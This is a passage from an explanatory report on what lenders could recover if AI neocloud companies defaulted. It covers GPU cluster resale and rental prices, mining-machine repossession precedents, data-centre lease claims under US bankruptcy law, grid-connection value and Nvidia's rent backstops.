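A lender that seizes a cluster with no paying customer can get its money back only by renting out the chips or selling them. Rough market estimates put a working cluster that is two or three years old at 50% to 70% of its original cost, and servers removed from the building at 30% to 50%. At these prices and on typical loan terms, a sale 18 months into the loan would repay 90% to 100% of the debt if the cluster were sold in working order, and 54% to 90% if the servers were removed and sold. These estimates are largely untested, and would probably be too high if the richest buyers lost interest in AI chips just as the neoclouds failed.

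### Why forced sales can go so cheaply

*Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992), by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, sets out the standard theory of fire sales. Specialised equipment is usually worth most to companies in the same industry, because they know how to use it. If one company fails through its own mistakes, its rivals can bid close to what the equipment would earn them. But if the whole industry is in trouble, the rivals are short of money too, and the seller has to turn to outsiders such as investment funds. Outsiders pay less because they must hire people to run the equipment and worry about overpaying for something they don't understand. The price can therefore fall far even when the equipment is as useful as before.

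Todd Pulvino looked for fire-sale discounts on used aircraft in *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (1998). Airlines that could borrow little more sold their narrow-body jets for about 14% less than the average market price. This discount appeared when the airline industry was depressed but not when it was booming. In a depressed market, jets sold to financial institutions went for about 30% less. Aircraft are unusually good collateral. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) points out that they have certified appraisers, standard maintenance logs and a resale market that dates back to the 1970s. GPUs have almost none of this, so their discounts could easily be larger.

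Neoclouds fit the theory well. They own similar chips, borrow from many of the same lenders, and found borrowing harder in the same few weeks of October 2026, so few of them could have bid for a failed rival's cluster.

Hyperscalers and some AI labs could bid for the chips, as well as other neoclouds. Hyperscalers earn most of their money from other businesses and have engineers who already run clusters of this size. If a neocloud failed because it had borrowed too much while its chips were still in demand, the sale would probably attract several capable bidders. They might still bid low, since few companies can take on 100,000 GPUs at once, but a lender could refuse a poor offer and keep the chips running.

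That reasoning is weaker if the cause is a fall in demand for AI. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) note in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that hyperscalers such as Oracle, Meta and Google have themselves begun to borrow for AI. More importantly, hyperscalers would have less reason to spend their cash on used chips. Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), from a newsletter on AI finance, argues that customers, lenders, insurers and chip suppliers all depend on AI demand continuing to grow. In the fire-sale theory, the best buyers want the asset but can't pay for it. After a slump in demand, the lender would gain little by waiting for hyperscalers to buy, because the obstacle would be their lack of interest in the chips rather than a lack of cash.

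### Why a running cluster is worth more than its parts

Training a large model requires thousands of GPUs to exchange results constantly, so builders connect them with a very fast network. They install the GPUs in racks designed for a particular building's power and cooling. Engineers then spend weeks finding bad cables and slow machines. A buyer who keeps the cluster in place doesn't have to repeat this work, and can start renting it out much sooner than one who has to build a site.

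Part of a cluster's value also lies in the staff who run it. McNulty cites Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, including 148 from GPU failures and 72 from memory failures. At that rate, about 9% of the GPUs would fail in a year, so a cluster of 200,000 would have about 50 failures a day. Some faulty GPUs keep working but produce wrong answers, which can spoil a training run without anybody noticing. The operations team learns which racks run hot and which cooling loops are unreliable, but they may leave during a bankruptcy. A small lender would find their knowledge very hard to replace. If Google or Microsoft took over the site, they would more likely lose some weeks of output while their own engineers got to know it.

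An existing customer contract can raise or lower a cluster's sale price. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million a year per megawatt of capacity, while five-year contracts signed by other companies bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. So in a shortage, a buyer might pay more for an empty cluster than for one committed to serving a customer at a low price for several more years. In a slump, the old contract would be the most valuable part of the sale.

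Data Gravity's secondary-market estimates are 50% to 70% for a two- or three-year-old cluster that a buyer takes over while it is running, and 30% to 50% for machines that the seller has to remove, test and sell separately in a distressed sale. The lower range doesn't include the cost of installing racks in a building they weren't designed for.

### A worked example

Consider a hypothetical loan. A neocloud's subsidiary buys a $1 billion cluster and borrows $750 million, or 75% of the cost, which is the middle of the 70% to 80% range that Nishball and colleagues report. The subsidiary is due to repay the principal evenly over four and a half years, or about $167 million a year. After 18 months it has repaid $250 million and owes $500 million. It then loses its customer and defaults. Selling the cluster costs 10% of the sale price.

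| Resale price as a share of original cost | Proceeds after selling costs | Recovery on the $500 million owed | Recovery if the default came before any repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $630 million | 100%, with $130 million left over | 84% |
| 50% | $450 million | 90% | 60% |
| 35% | $315 million | 63% | 42% |

The lenders break even at a resale price of about 56% of cost. In the last row they are $185 million short, which they could try to collect from the parent company if it had guaranteed the loan. The final column shows how much the lenders depend on those first 18 months of repayments.

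Feeley reaches a gloomier result with a similar example because he leaves out repayments. He takes a $1 billion cluster with $700 million of debt, assumes its resale value falls as far as H100 rents did, to about $430 million after two years, and compares that with the original debt. But if the borrower repaid evenly over four and a half years, it would owe only about $389 million by then. The sale would raise $387 million after selling costs, almost enough to cover the debt. His warning applies much better to borrowers that repay slowly and plan to refinance.

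### Keep renting, sell in place, or remove the servers

Lenders can avoid selling a cluster at a bad time by renting it out. Lenders to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, negotiated this right in a $5 billion financing in June 2025. According to McNulty, they can take over Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until the loan is repaid.

If rents fell, the cluster in the example could lose 30% of its cash after running costs and the lenders would still be paid on schedule. This assumes that the loan charges 8% interest and that the cluster's cash after running costs was 1.3 times its debt payments in the first year. Nishball and colleagues give 1.3 as the least that banks want when Nvidia has promised a minimum income. At that ratio, the cluster would produce about $286 million a year after running costs, while a year's interest and principal would have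 dropped to about $200 million by the time of the default.

They could bear a smaller fall in rents than this, because power and staff cost about the same whatever the rent. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* puts typical gross margins at 55% to 65% before depreciation. At a 60% margin, rents could drop only 18% before the cash fell short of the debt payments. If rents dropped 40%, the cluster would produce about $95 million a year, enough to pay the interest and about a third of the principal due. Lenders could wait for rents to recover, but chips age quickly, and McKinsey thinks the price of a GPU-hour could fall by half or more over five years.

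Selling the cluster in place would usually bring the best price, provided the buyer can also use the building. The landlord has to accept the buyer as a tenant, and somebody has to pay for power and repairs until the deal closes. A lender that can't find a good buyer can bid the debt it is owed instead of cash and take the cluster, but it then needs someone to run it.

Removing the servers looks like the worst choice on Data Gravity's figures, but lenders sometimes have to do it, for example because the landlord has ended the lease or the building has no power. Older servers with eight air-cooled GPUs are fairly easy to move. Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks, which join 72 Blackwell GPUs into one system, are much harder to split up or install in an ordinary building.

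An exception is a neocloud that fails because its building is late, since many of its servers may still be in their boxes. In a shortage, a buyer with a finished site could pay close to the price of new ones. That would help lenders when the borrower has repaid least, but they would need to sell quickly because even unused chips lose value when Nvidia releases better ones.

### What the chips were renting and selling for

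The reported 57% fall in H100 rents comes from an index compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the firm averages prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and online marketplaces every hour, gives the hyperscalers more weight, and adds a survey of contract prices. The index fell from $6.62 per GPU-hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.84 in October 2025, and was $2.80 in March 2026.

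That index is a poor guide to what a neocloud earns from a committed customer. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis's price range for one-year H100 contracts fell less, by 43%, from about $2.98 to $1.70. By April 2026 it had risen 41% in six months, to $2.40. H100s available to rent without a fixed commitment had sold out by February. Feeley wrote in October that a sustained recovery in H100 rents would change his mind, but that he didn't see one. Contract prices had recovered substantially well before then.

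The recovery also went against a common forecast. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that most people had expected H100 rents to drop considerably once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived in large numbers. By spring 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

Readings of H100 rents from later in 2026 come from several firms and don't form a single series. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the trading platform Ornn recorded a 22% rise in a month, but rents had swung between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within 30 days. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) shows how much a reading depends on whether the index uses completed rentals or advertised prices.

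Blackwell rents were higher than in the spring, though not all were still rising. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports large gains since May for the B200, while The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that rents for the newer B300 fell in November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) also reports a fall for the B300, but gives a rent about 50% higher than The Business Times' figure.

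| Date in 2026 | Chip | Rent per GPU-hour | Method and main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | H100 | $2.10 to $2.70 | Range for one-year contracts from SemiAnalysis; covers the middle half of prices and assumes the customer prepays 25% |
| 7 September | H100, H200, B200 | $3.28, $4.56, $6.75 | Ornn's hourly cloud rents, from 정; they move a great deal within a month |
| 12–18 October | H100 | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised rates, from EconoTimes; customers may pay less |
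| 16 October | H100 | $2.74 | Completed neocloud rentals, also from EconoTimes; large rentals count for more |
| November | B200 | Up 28% since May | Silicon Data's spot rents, from TMTPost; 24-month contracts rose only 14% |
| 24 November | B300 | $7.19, down from $7.72 at the end of October | Liquid Compute's index, from The Business Times; other measures are much higher |
| 28 November | B200, B300 | $9.52, $10.85 | "Implied" prices from EconoTimes; not a direct record of completed rentals |

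Prices in large private deals may differ from all of these. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* found in May that neoclouds listed the B200 and B300 at prices within a few percent of each other, but that larger negotiated deals didn't follow that pattern.

Resale prices are harder to find. The most encouraging evidence for lenders is Barkr's monthly index, which reached a record 118.2 in March 2026, up from 100 in July 2024. Barkr compares each GPU model with itself over time, so a typical model's price was about 18% higher than 20 months earlier. But the index relies partly on public listings and on Barkr's own transaction data, and it can't show what would happen to prices if someone offered 50,000 GPUs at once.

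IntuitionLabs cites used H100s at $15,000 to $28,000 but says it couldn't obtain eBay's records of completed sales. Those prices are at least plausible, since an H100 rented 80% of the time at $2.74 an hour would bring in about $19,000 a year before running costs. Prices for the older A100 are even less clear. IntuitionLabs links to a Reddit post that puts one version at $2,000 to $4,000 on eBay, and to the industry site Hashrate Index, where refurbished ones cost about $7,800. According to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*, a dealer listed a dismantled cluster of 9,600 A100s in October for $59.7 million. That asking price works out to about $6,200 per GPU, including the racks and processors.

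The used-chip market is also tiny compared with the debt. The broadest public record of used data-centre GPU sales, described by Data Gravity, covers 10,911 units sold for $26.3 million over three years. The average price was about $2,400, so most of the units were probably much older or cheaper than an H100. The cluster in the worked example cost 38 times as much as all of them together. New marketplaces may help in time. One opened in July, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), but according to Data Gravity the marketplace publishes reference prices without handling the chips or completing trades itself.

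### A burst of selling in November

Events in Asia gave an early indication of how the market handles hurried sales. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced AI chips. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a week, sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) describes data centres trying to rent their spare capacity to American customers instead.

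The damage to rents was modest at first. B300 rents fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November on Liquid Compute's index, and some of that fall may have come before the rule. B200 and H100 rents rose in the week to 28 November, which suggests that other customers wanted the capacity. However, the evidence covers only a few days, and Stan reports offers to sell but not the prices of completed sales. Export limits also prevented lawful sales to China, where Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found B300 servers on sale at five to six times US prices.

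The shortage showed some signs of easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in late November. In December, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported brokers' accounts of startups that might have rented too many servers. A big forced sale would do more harm if it coincided with such a surplus and a new generation of chips. *AI Chip Lifespans*, on Princeton's CITP Blog, compares this with Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value a year. Chips normally pass to less demanding users as they age, but those users can't absorb a large number at once.

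### What happened to the mining machines of 2022

Lenders have repossessed computing machines in large numbers once before. During the 2021 bitcoin boom, mining companies borrowed against the specialised machines that earn new bitcoin, and by mid-2022 analysts put such loans at up to $4 billion. Bitcoin lost almost two-thirds of its value in 2022. The price of the most efficient machines fell by 87%, from about $119 per terahash (a unit of computing speed) in May 2021 to just under $16 in December 2022, according to the mining-services company Luxor.

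One lender, the bitcoin finance company NYDIG, was involved in three of the biggest cases. In August 2022, the miner Stronghold agreed to hand over about 26,200 machines to NYDIG and an affiliate in return for cancelling $67.4 million of debt, or about $2,600 a machine. Six months later Core Scientific, which was in Chapter 11, agreed to give NYDIG about 27,400 machines to settle a debt of $38.6 million, or about $1,400 a machine. The lower figure is in line with the fall in prices, though the two fleets may have contained different models.

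The third case is closer to the structure that neoclouds use. Iris Energy had put its machines in special-purpose subsidiaries with non-recourse loans from NYDIG. By November 2022 the machines were producing about $2 million a month, while the loan payments were about $7 million a month. Iris let the subsidiaries default on $107.8 million of debt and switched the machines off. NYDIG went to court in Canada, and the court appointed a receiver. In 2024 Iris agreed to pay $20 million to settle the dispute. The parent company survived and, now called IREN, rents AI chips to Microsoft.

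NYDIG took machines instead of cash, so its recovery depends on when it sold them or how long it ran them. At Luxor's December 2022 price, Stronghold's machines, with a combined speed of about 2.5 million terahashes per second, would have been worth roughly $39 million, or 58% of the cancelled debt. Iris's machines, with a combined speed of about 3.6 million, would have been worth roughly $57 million, or 52% of the loans. The settlement would raise the Iris recovery to 71%, before accounting for legal costs and two years of delay. NYDIG may have done better if it kept the machines until bitcoin recovered.

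These recoveries are probably too pessimistic for a neocloud that fails during a chip shortage. A mining machine can do only one kind of calculation, whereas a GPU can serve thousands of different businesses, some of them very rich. A fall in bitcoin's price reduces a mining machine's value to every buyer at once. The natural buyers were other miners, and nearly all of them were in trouble, which is the condition for a fire sale in Shleifer and Vishny's theory. The miners also had no customer like Meta with a contract to keep paying.

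In other ways the miners' lenders had an easier job. Mining machines were separate boxes that worked without a fast network, so moving them took away little of their value. The lenders had also lent far less, since CoreWeave alone owed more than ten times the total of all mining loans. But if demand for AI collapsed, GPUs would share the mining machines' main weakness. An 87% fall in resale prices would leave the lenders in the worked example with $117 million, or 23% of what they were owed.

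### Could one forced sale cause others?

A single cheap sale can hurt borrowers who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a neocloud owes $500 million on a cluster appraised at $700 million, and its loan agreement limits the debt to 80% of the appraised value. A failed rival then sells an identical cluster for $500 million. If the appraiser adopts that price, the neocloud can owe only $400 million and must repay $100 million at once. If it can't, its lender may force another sale, which could lower the next appraisal.

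CoreWeave's main loans don't appear to work this way. Data Gravity searched the agreement for DDTL 5.5 and found no mention of an appraisal, a loan-to-value limit or a liquidation value. As with DDTL 4.0, the test is whether the cash covers the debt payments, so a borrower whose customer kept paying could ignore its rival's sale. The interest rates also suggest that lenders look more to customers' payments than to the chips' value. CoreWeave pays much more on DDTL 5.5, whose customers are weaker, than on the loan backed by Meta, although the hardware is broadly the same.

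This makes a rapid chain of forced sales less likely, but losses could still spread slowly. DDTL 5.5 runs longer than the three-year contracts behind it, so its lenders need someone to rent the chips again at a good price. More generally, Data Gravity expects contracts signed in 2023 and 2024 to start ending in 2027. If lenders had seized many chips by then and were renting them out cheaply, healthy neoclouds would have to renew at lower rents. Some would then fail the cash tests that had protected them from falling resale prices.

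One bad recovery would affect new borrowing sooner. Lenders might advance 60% of the cost of new chips instead of 75%, so a neocloud planning a $1 billion cluster would have to find another $150 million. With fewer neoclouds able to buy, resale prices would fall further. Parent guarantees could also spread losses from one loan to another, even if chip prices didn't change. If CoreWeave had to cover a $185 million shortfall on one cluster, it would have $185 million less to cover a shortfall on the next.

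## What would happen to the data centres, leases and power connections?

A data centre with working power would probably have a new tenant within months of a neocloud's failure, as long as AI chips stayed in demand. An unfinished one might not get electricity for years. The bankrupt tenant would pay little of the rent due under a 15-year lease, because US law limits the landlord's claim to between one and three years' rent. Power connections should hold their value better than chips, but they start out worth much less and usually belong to someone other than the neocloud.

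### What a failed tenant leaves behind

A site is easiest to hand over when it has power and is already full of running chips. If the landlord accepts the new operator and enough engineers stay, the handover might take a few weeks. If lenders remove the servers, the next tenant has to bring its own. Installing and testing a large cluster takes a few months, and longer if the new chips need different cooling.

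Other sites are built but still lack chips or power. A hall without chips may be empty only because its tenant ran out of money, and a hyperscaler with chips on order could move in fairly quickly. If the hall lacks power, even a well-funded tenant can't use it until the utility finishes its work. Meanwhile the landlord owes interest on the building and may be collecting no rent.

The buyer of a planned or half-built site gets land, permits, a place in the queue for a grid connection and perhaps some foundations. Construction alone usually takes a year or two. Orders for transformers and generators may be the most valuable asset, because the buyer can send that equipment to a different site.

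Nscale's planned data centre at Loughton, north-east of London, lost its tenant in October 2026, apparently because its grid connection was delayed. Microsoft had agreed the year before to rent a supercomputer there with more than 23,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nscale had pledged £2 billion for the site. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that electricity was due by the end of 2026, but that Nscale then learned the connection would not come until the 2030s. Microsoft confirmed its withdrawal on 19 October, according to *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). It was the site's only publicly announced customer, according to *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026).

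The direct damage to Nscale was limited. Its agreements with Microsoft were worth $44 billion and ran until 2033, and a person familiar with the deals said Loughton accounted for only a small part. The companies were still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States. But the news came a month after Nscale filed for its share sale, and OpenAI had already dropped a British project with Nscale and Nvidia earlier in the year, blaming high energy costs. Investors therefore had good reason to ask whether Nscale's other sites would get power on time. Nscale said the London grid problem didn't affect its other contracts and it was looking for another source of power for Loughton. If Nscale failed before finding one, a buyer of the site would be paying mainly for land and a distant connection date.

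### Fifteen-year leases and five-year customers

A lease of about 15 years suits the landlord, which has to repay the debt on the building. Customers of neoclouds usually sign for one to five years, partly because they don't want to be stuck with old chips. Suppose a neocloud leases a building for 15 years at $100 million a year and fills it with chips for a customer on a five-year contract. When the contract ends, the neocloud still owes $1 billion in rent and its chips are several generations old. To keep the building full until the lease ends, it would probably have to buy new chips twice, and borrow each time. The landlord therefore relies on its tenant being able to raise money five and ten years into the lease.

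Rent is a fairly small share of what a working site earns, though. The neocloud Fluidstack agreed to pay the bitcoin miner Cipher Mining about $3 billion over ten years for 168 megawatts in Texas, according to Davis Polk's *Cipher Mining 168 MW, 10-year AI hosting agreement with Fluidstack*. That is about $1.8 million a year per megawatt, while five-year customer contracts bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. A bankrupt neocloud would want to keep the leases on sites with paying customers and drop the leases on empty ones. If market rents had risen, it could also sell an old, cheap lease. US bankruptcy law generally allows this even if the lease forbids transfers, as long as the buyer can show it will pay.

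Some landlords could run short of cash before they found a new tenant. Core Scientific, which depends heavily on CoreWeave, has drawn $925 million of a 364-day loan. Cape Fear Advisors report that any fee a tenant pays for ending its lease must go towards repaying this loan. Core Scientific can't draw the last $200 million unless its shares are worth at least $3 billion in total. If CoreWeave failed, Core Scientific's rent, share price and ability to borrow could all fall at once.

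### What a landlord can claim

A company in Chapter 11 has 120 days to decide whether to keep a lease on business premises, and the court can give it another 90. It must generally pay the rent in the meantime. If it rejects the lease, the landlord gets the building back and has an unsecured claim for the lost rent. Section 502(b)(6) of the US Bankruptcy Code caps this claim at the greater of one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, up to three years. The landlord can also claim any rent already overdue.

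If the neocloud in the example files for bankruptcy after one year, it has 14 years of rent left, worth $1.4 billion. Fifteen percent of 14 years is 2.1 years, so the cap is 2.1 years of rent, or $210 million. The landlord can claim only what it loses, so finding a new tenant quickly reduces the claim. The table assumes that the new tenant pays the same rent and that unsecured creditors get 40 cents on the dollar.

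| How long the building stands empty | Lost rent | Claim allowed | Payment from the bankrupt tenant | Landlord's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $100 million | $100 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| 4 years | $400 million | $210 million | $84 million | $316 million |
| 14 years | $1.4 billion | $210 million | $84 million | About $1.3 billion |

The landlord's loss depends far more on how soon it finds a new tenant than on its bankruptcy claim. The cap on that claim mainly helps the neocloud's other creditors, including its bondholders, who would otherwise share the remaining assets with a landlord claiming more than a decade of rent.

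The cap applies only to leases of real property, so it might not cover every data-centre contract. Many of these contracts are hosting or colocation agreements that combine space with power, cooling and maintenance. A court might treat one as a contract for services, and the landlord could then claim more. Courts also disagree about whether the 15% refers to the remaining time or the remaining rent, which matters if the rent rises each year. English law has no similar cap, although a landlord there must still deduct from its claim the rent it can expect from a new tenant.

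### Google's guarantees of Fluidstack's rent

The cap protects a bankrupt tenant, but it generally doesn't protect a solvent company that has guaranteed the tenant's rent. A guarantee from a company like Google is therefore worth much more than a claim against the tenant. Google has backed Fluidstack's leases from Cipher and from another bitcoin miner, TeraWulf. Paul, Weiss, the law firm that advised TeraWulf, describes the TeraWulf leases in two announcements, *TeraWulf to expand AI hosting agreements with Fluidstack* and *TeraWulf expands data center partnership with Fluidstack*.

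| Landlord | Contracted revenue | Average per year | Google's guarantee | Years of payments covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf, first agreements | $6.7bn over 10 years | $670m | $3.2bn | 4.8 |
| Cipher, Barber Lake, Texas | $3bn over 10 years | $300m | $1.4bn | 4.7 |
| TeraWulf, Abernathy, Texas | $9.5bn over 25 years | $380m | $1.3bn | 3.4 |

In return, Google received warrants (rights to buy shares) equivalent to about 14% of TeraWulf and 5.4% of Cipher. Bloomberg's *Google Backs Crypto Miner Deal In Rush for AI Data Centers* (2025) described the Cipher guarantee as the second such deal in two months.

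If Fluidstack went bankrupt in the United States at the start of the Cipher lease and the cap on landlords' claims applied, Cipher could claim at most 1.5 years' rent, or $450 million. If it recovered 40 cents on the dollar, it would receive $180 million. Google's promise is worth up to $1.4 billion, which the company can easily afford.

However, the guarantees cover less than half of the contracted payments. They are meant to support the debt that pays for the buildings, so they protect the landlords' lenders better than the landlords' shareholders. They also give Google a strong reason to find another tenant, or use the buildings itself, rather than pay for empty halls.

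### How Compute North's sites were sold

Bitcoin mining provides a precedent for the sale of powered sites. Compute North, a Minnesota company, supplied buildings and electricity for other companies' mining machines, so it was closer to a neocloud's landlord than to a neocloud. It filed for Chapter 11 in September 2022, owing up to $500 million to at least 200 creditors. Bitcoin's price had collapsed, and a 280-megawatt site beside a Texas wind farm had opened months late because approval to draw power was delayed.

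Most of the important sites had new owners or operators by the end of the year. Generate Capital, a lender, had already taken control of the subsidiaries that owned two large sites, at Kearney in Nebraska and Granbury in Texas. It bought Compute North's remaining interest in them for $5 million. US Bitcoin Corp, another mining company, took over running Generate's sites and bought Compute North's half of the one beside the wind farm. Foundry, a mining-services company, took some of the smaller sites.

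The $5 million price understates what Kearney and Granbury were worth, because Generate was buying only what was left after its own, much larger loans. In December 2023, it agreed to sell both sites for $178.6 million to Marathon Digital, which had been one of Compute North's main customers. By then, bitcoin's price had more than doubled and Generate may have spent money on the sites, so a lender that had to sell in late 2022 would probably have received much less.

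Neocloud sites could pass from landlord to lender to customer in a similar way. Compute North found a buyer in only a few months, even in a terrible market. But its sites were cheap to run without their original owner, because mining machines need much less attention than a GPU cluster.

### Do power connections hold their value better than chips?

Feeley argues that when neoclouds restructure, most of the recoverable value will be in sites that already have power and the right to draw it. Nvidia makes more chips every quarter, but a new grid connection can take years. Prices for bitcoin miners' sites give his argument some support.

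| Site | Sale | Price | Power capacity | Price per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helios, West Texas | Argo Blockchain to Galaxy Digital, December 2022 | $65m | 180 MW | $0.36m |
| Kearney and Granbury | Generate to Marathon, December 2023 | $178.6m | 390 MW | $0.46m |
| Rockdale, Texas | Rhodium to Riot Platforms, April 2025 | $185m | 125 MW | $1.48m |

Argo sold its Helios campus to Galaxy to avoid bankruptcy, and Galaxy later leased it to CoreWeave for AI. Rhodium was in Chapter 11 when it sold its Rockdale operation to Riot, its landlord. The Rockdale price is harder to interpret because the deal also settled the two companies' lawsuits and Riot paid partly in shares. Still, powered sites seem to have become considerably more valuable between late 2023 and 2025, while H100 rental prices fell by more than half.

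Feeley's evidence on waiting times is weaker. He cites a median of 61 months from connection request to operation for US power projects completed in 2025, but that figure covers projects that supply electricity, such as power stations and solar farms. Data centres consume electricity and go through a different process, which may be faster or, as at Loughton, slower.

His historical example also weakens his argument. Global Crossing spent more than $15 billion on a fibre-optic network, and in 2003 a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million. That price valued all the shares at about $407 million, which with the remaining $200 million of debt gives a total of roughly $600 million, or 4% of what the network had cost. The cables were long-lived and slow to replace, like a grid connection, but there were far too many of them. A power connection will hold its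 value only as long as power is scarce, and a fall in demand for AI would reduce that scarcity.

Even a power connection that kept all its value would do little to cover chip lenders' losses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that about $35 billion of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre went to Nvidia, or $35 million per megawatt. A $1 billion cluster would therefore use about 29 megawatts. At the Rockdale price, a site with that much power would be worth about $42 million, which is less than the loss from a 5% fall in the value of the chips. Powered sites have probably become more expensive since that sale, but the price would have to rise many times over to offset a large fall in chip values.

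Chip lenders usually couldn't collect that money anyway, because the land and often the agreement with the utility belong to the neocloud's landlord. Feeley's argument applies best to companies that own their sites and to the landlords' lenders.

Some sites would also be hard to sell to another AI company. Bitcoin miners often chose remote places with cheap electricity and could switch off when power was short, so their sites may have no fast fibre link, no backup supply and few engineers nearby. Cooling is often a bigger obstacle. An Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs uses about 120 kilowatts or more, while many older halls can cool only 10 to 20 kilowatts per rack, so a buyer might have to rebuild most of the interior.

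The buyer of a site may not get the seller's full right to draw power. A utility normally agrees to supply a named customer at a particular site. It may ask a new owner for a larger deposit or a new technical study, and some agreements let it give unused capacity to others. A 200-megawatt connection is worth much less if the utility will promise the buyer only 80 megawatts.

### Fermi's campus without a signed tenant

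Fermi, a company co-founded by the former US energy secretary Rick Perry, planned an 11-gigawatt campus near Amarillo, Texas, before it had a customer. The campus would generate its own power from gas turbines and, later, nuclear reactors. A prospective tenant signed a non-binding letter of intent in September 2025 and offered up to $150 million towards construction. Converge Digest's *Fermi faces market turbulence as first Project Matador tenant steps back* reports that the construction agreement ended before Fermi had received any of the money. At the time, Fermi still expected to deliver its first gigawatt by the end of 2026, according to Bisnow's *Rick Perry's Fermi Loses $150M In Construction Funding From Prospective Tenant*.

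Fermi kept borrowing to buy equipment. AJ Bell's *Fermi secures $500 million loan to support energy campus build-out* describes a $500 million non-recourse loan, partly to pay for three Siemens turbines. Holloway (2026), in *Fermi shares jump ~14% on AMD credit support deal*, reported that Fermi's shares rose by more than 14% in October 2026 when the chipmaker AMD agreed to support its credit for the first phase. On 5 December, Cape Fear Advisors put the effective interest rates on Fermi's turbine and equipment loans at 12.3% to 16.9%, and said the campus's only tenant document was a non-binding letter of intent.

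CoreWeave pays 7% on the loan backed by Meta's contract, so lenders evidently valued a committed customer more than scarce power equipment. Construction risk explains part of the difference in interest rates. If Fermi defaulted, its lenders might still recover a good deal of their money, because other developers want gas turbines too. But that could involve moving the turbines elsewhere, which would leave the campus with much less power to offer a tenant.

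### Who pays for an unused grid connection

A large new electricity user normally pays for the equipment that serves it alone, such as a substation at its site. Utilities often spread the cost of wider improvements, such as new transmission lines, across all their customers over decades. This works if the data centre uses the power and pays its share. If it never opens, households and other businesses may have to cover that share through higher bills.

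Several US states now require large electricity users to make longer commitments. Under rules that Ohio's regulator approved in July 2025, new data centres above 25 megawatts in AEP Ohio's area must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up period. Developers must also show that they can afford the project, and must pay a fee if they cancel it. AEP Ohio's list of proposed data centres then shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many developers were never sure of their plans.

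A minimum charge protects a utility only if the company that signed the contract can pay it. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on a site and expects $20 million a year in minimum charges for 12 years. The user goes bankrupt after three years, having paid $60 million, and the utility holds a $40 million deposit. Leaving aside interest, the utility is $100 million short. It can file a claim for the rest, but most of that claim is likely to be unsecured. A deposit or bank guarantee protects households better than a long contract with a financially weak company. If the landlord signed the contract with the utility, the tenant's bankruptcy doesn't cancel it, and the landlord has to keep paying for power that nobody is using.

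In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem proposed in July 2026 that large data centres pay a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer, or about £12 million to £36 million for a 50-megawatt project. Ingham reports that developers would get the deposit back once the site had power and lose it if the project left the queue early. The deposit would discourage speculative projects from holding up others, but it would offer no protection if a neocloud failed after its site had opened.

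Deposits and minimum charges also do little to hold down the price of electricity itself. In PJM, the electricity market that covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, power suppliers bid in auctions to guarantee capacity. The market's independent monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres added about $9.3 billion to the cost of capacity for the year to May 2026. Customers pay these costs even if some of the expected data centres never open, and they get no refund from a bankrupt neocloud's deposit with its local utility.

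## Could Nvidia's guarantees prevent the failures, and what if they were called?

Nvidia's guarantees could keep the loans on some chips paid even if rents fell by more than half. They would protect a neocloud's bondholders and shareholders much less, and many neocloud loans have no Nvidia guarantee. Nvidia could easily afford the promises it had disclosed by late 2026 if its sales held up. In a severe slump it could probably still pay, but it would have little reason to offer new guarantees to companies that needed them.

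### How a backstop divides the rent

In the main kind of backstop, Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's chips at agreed prices, usually for six years. The neocloud turns to Nvidia only if it can't find customers who will pay more. In return, Nvidia takes a share of whatever customers pay above the guaranteed price.

In an example from Nishball and colleagues for Nvidia's GB300 systems, customers pay $6.75 an hour for each GPU in the first year. The guaranteed price is $3.68, and Nvidia takes 40% of the $3.07 above it. Nvidia therefore gets $1.23 an hour and the neocloud keeps $5.52.

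Now suppose the market rent drops to $2.50 an hour. The neocloud hands the chips to Nvidia and collects $3.68. Nvidia can use them itself or rent them out, but it loses $1.18 an hour if it rents them at the market price.

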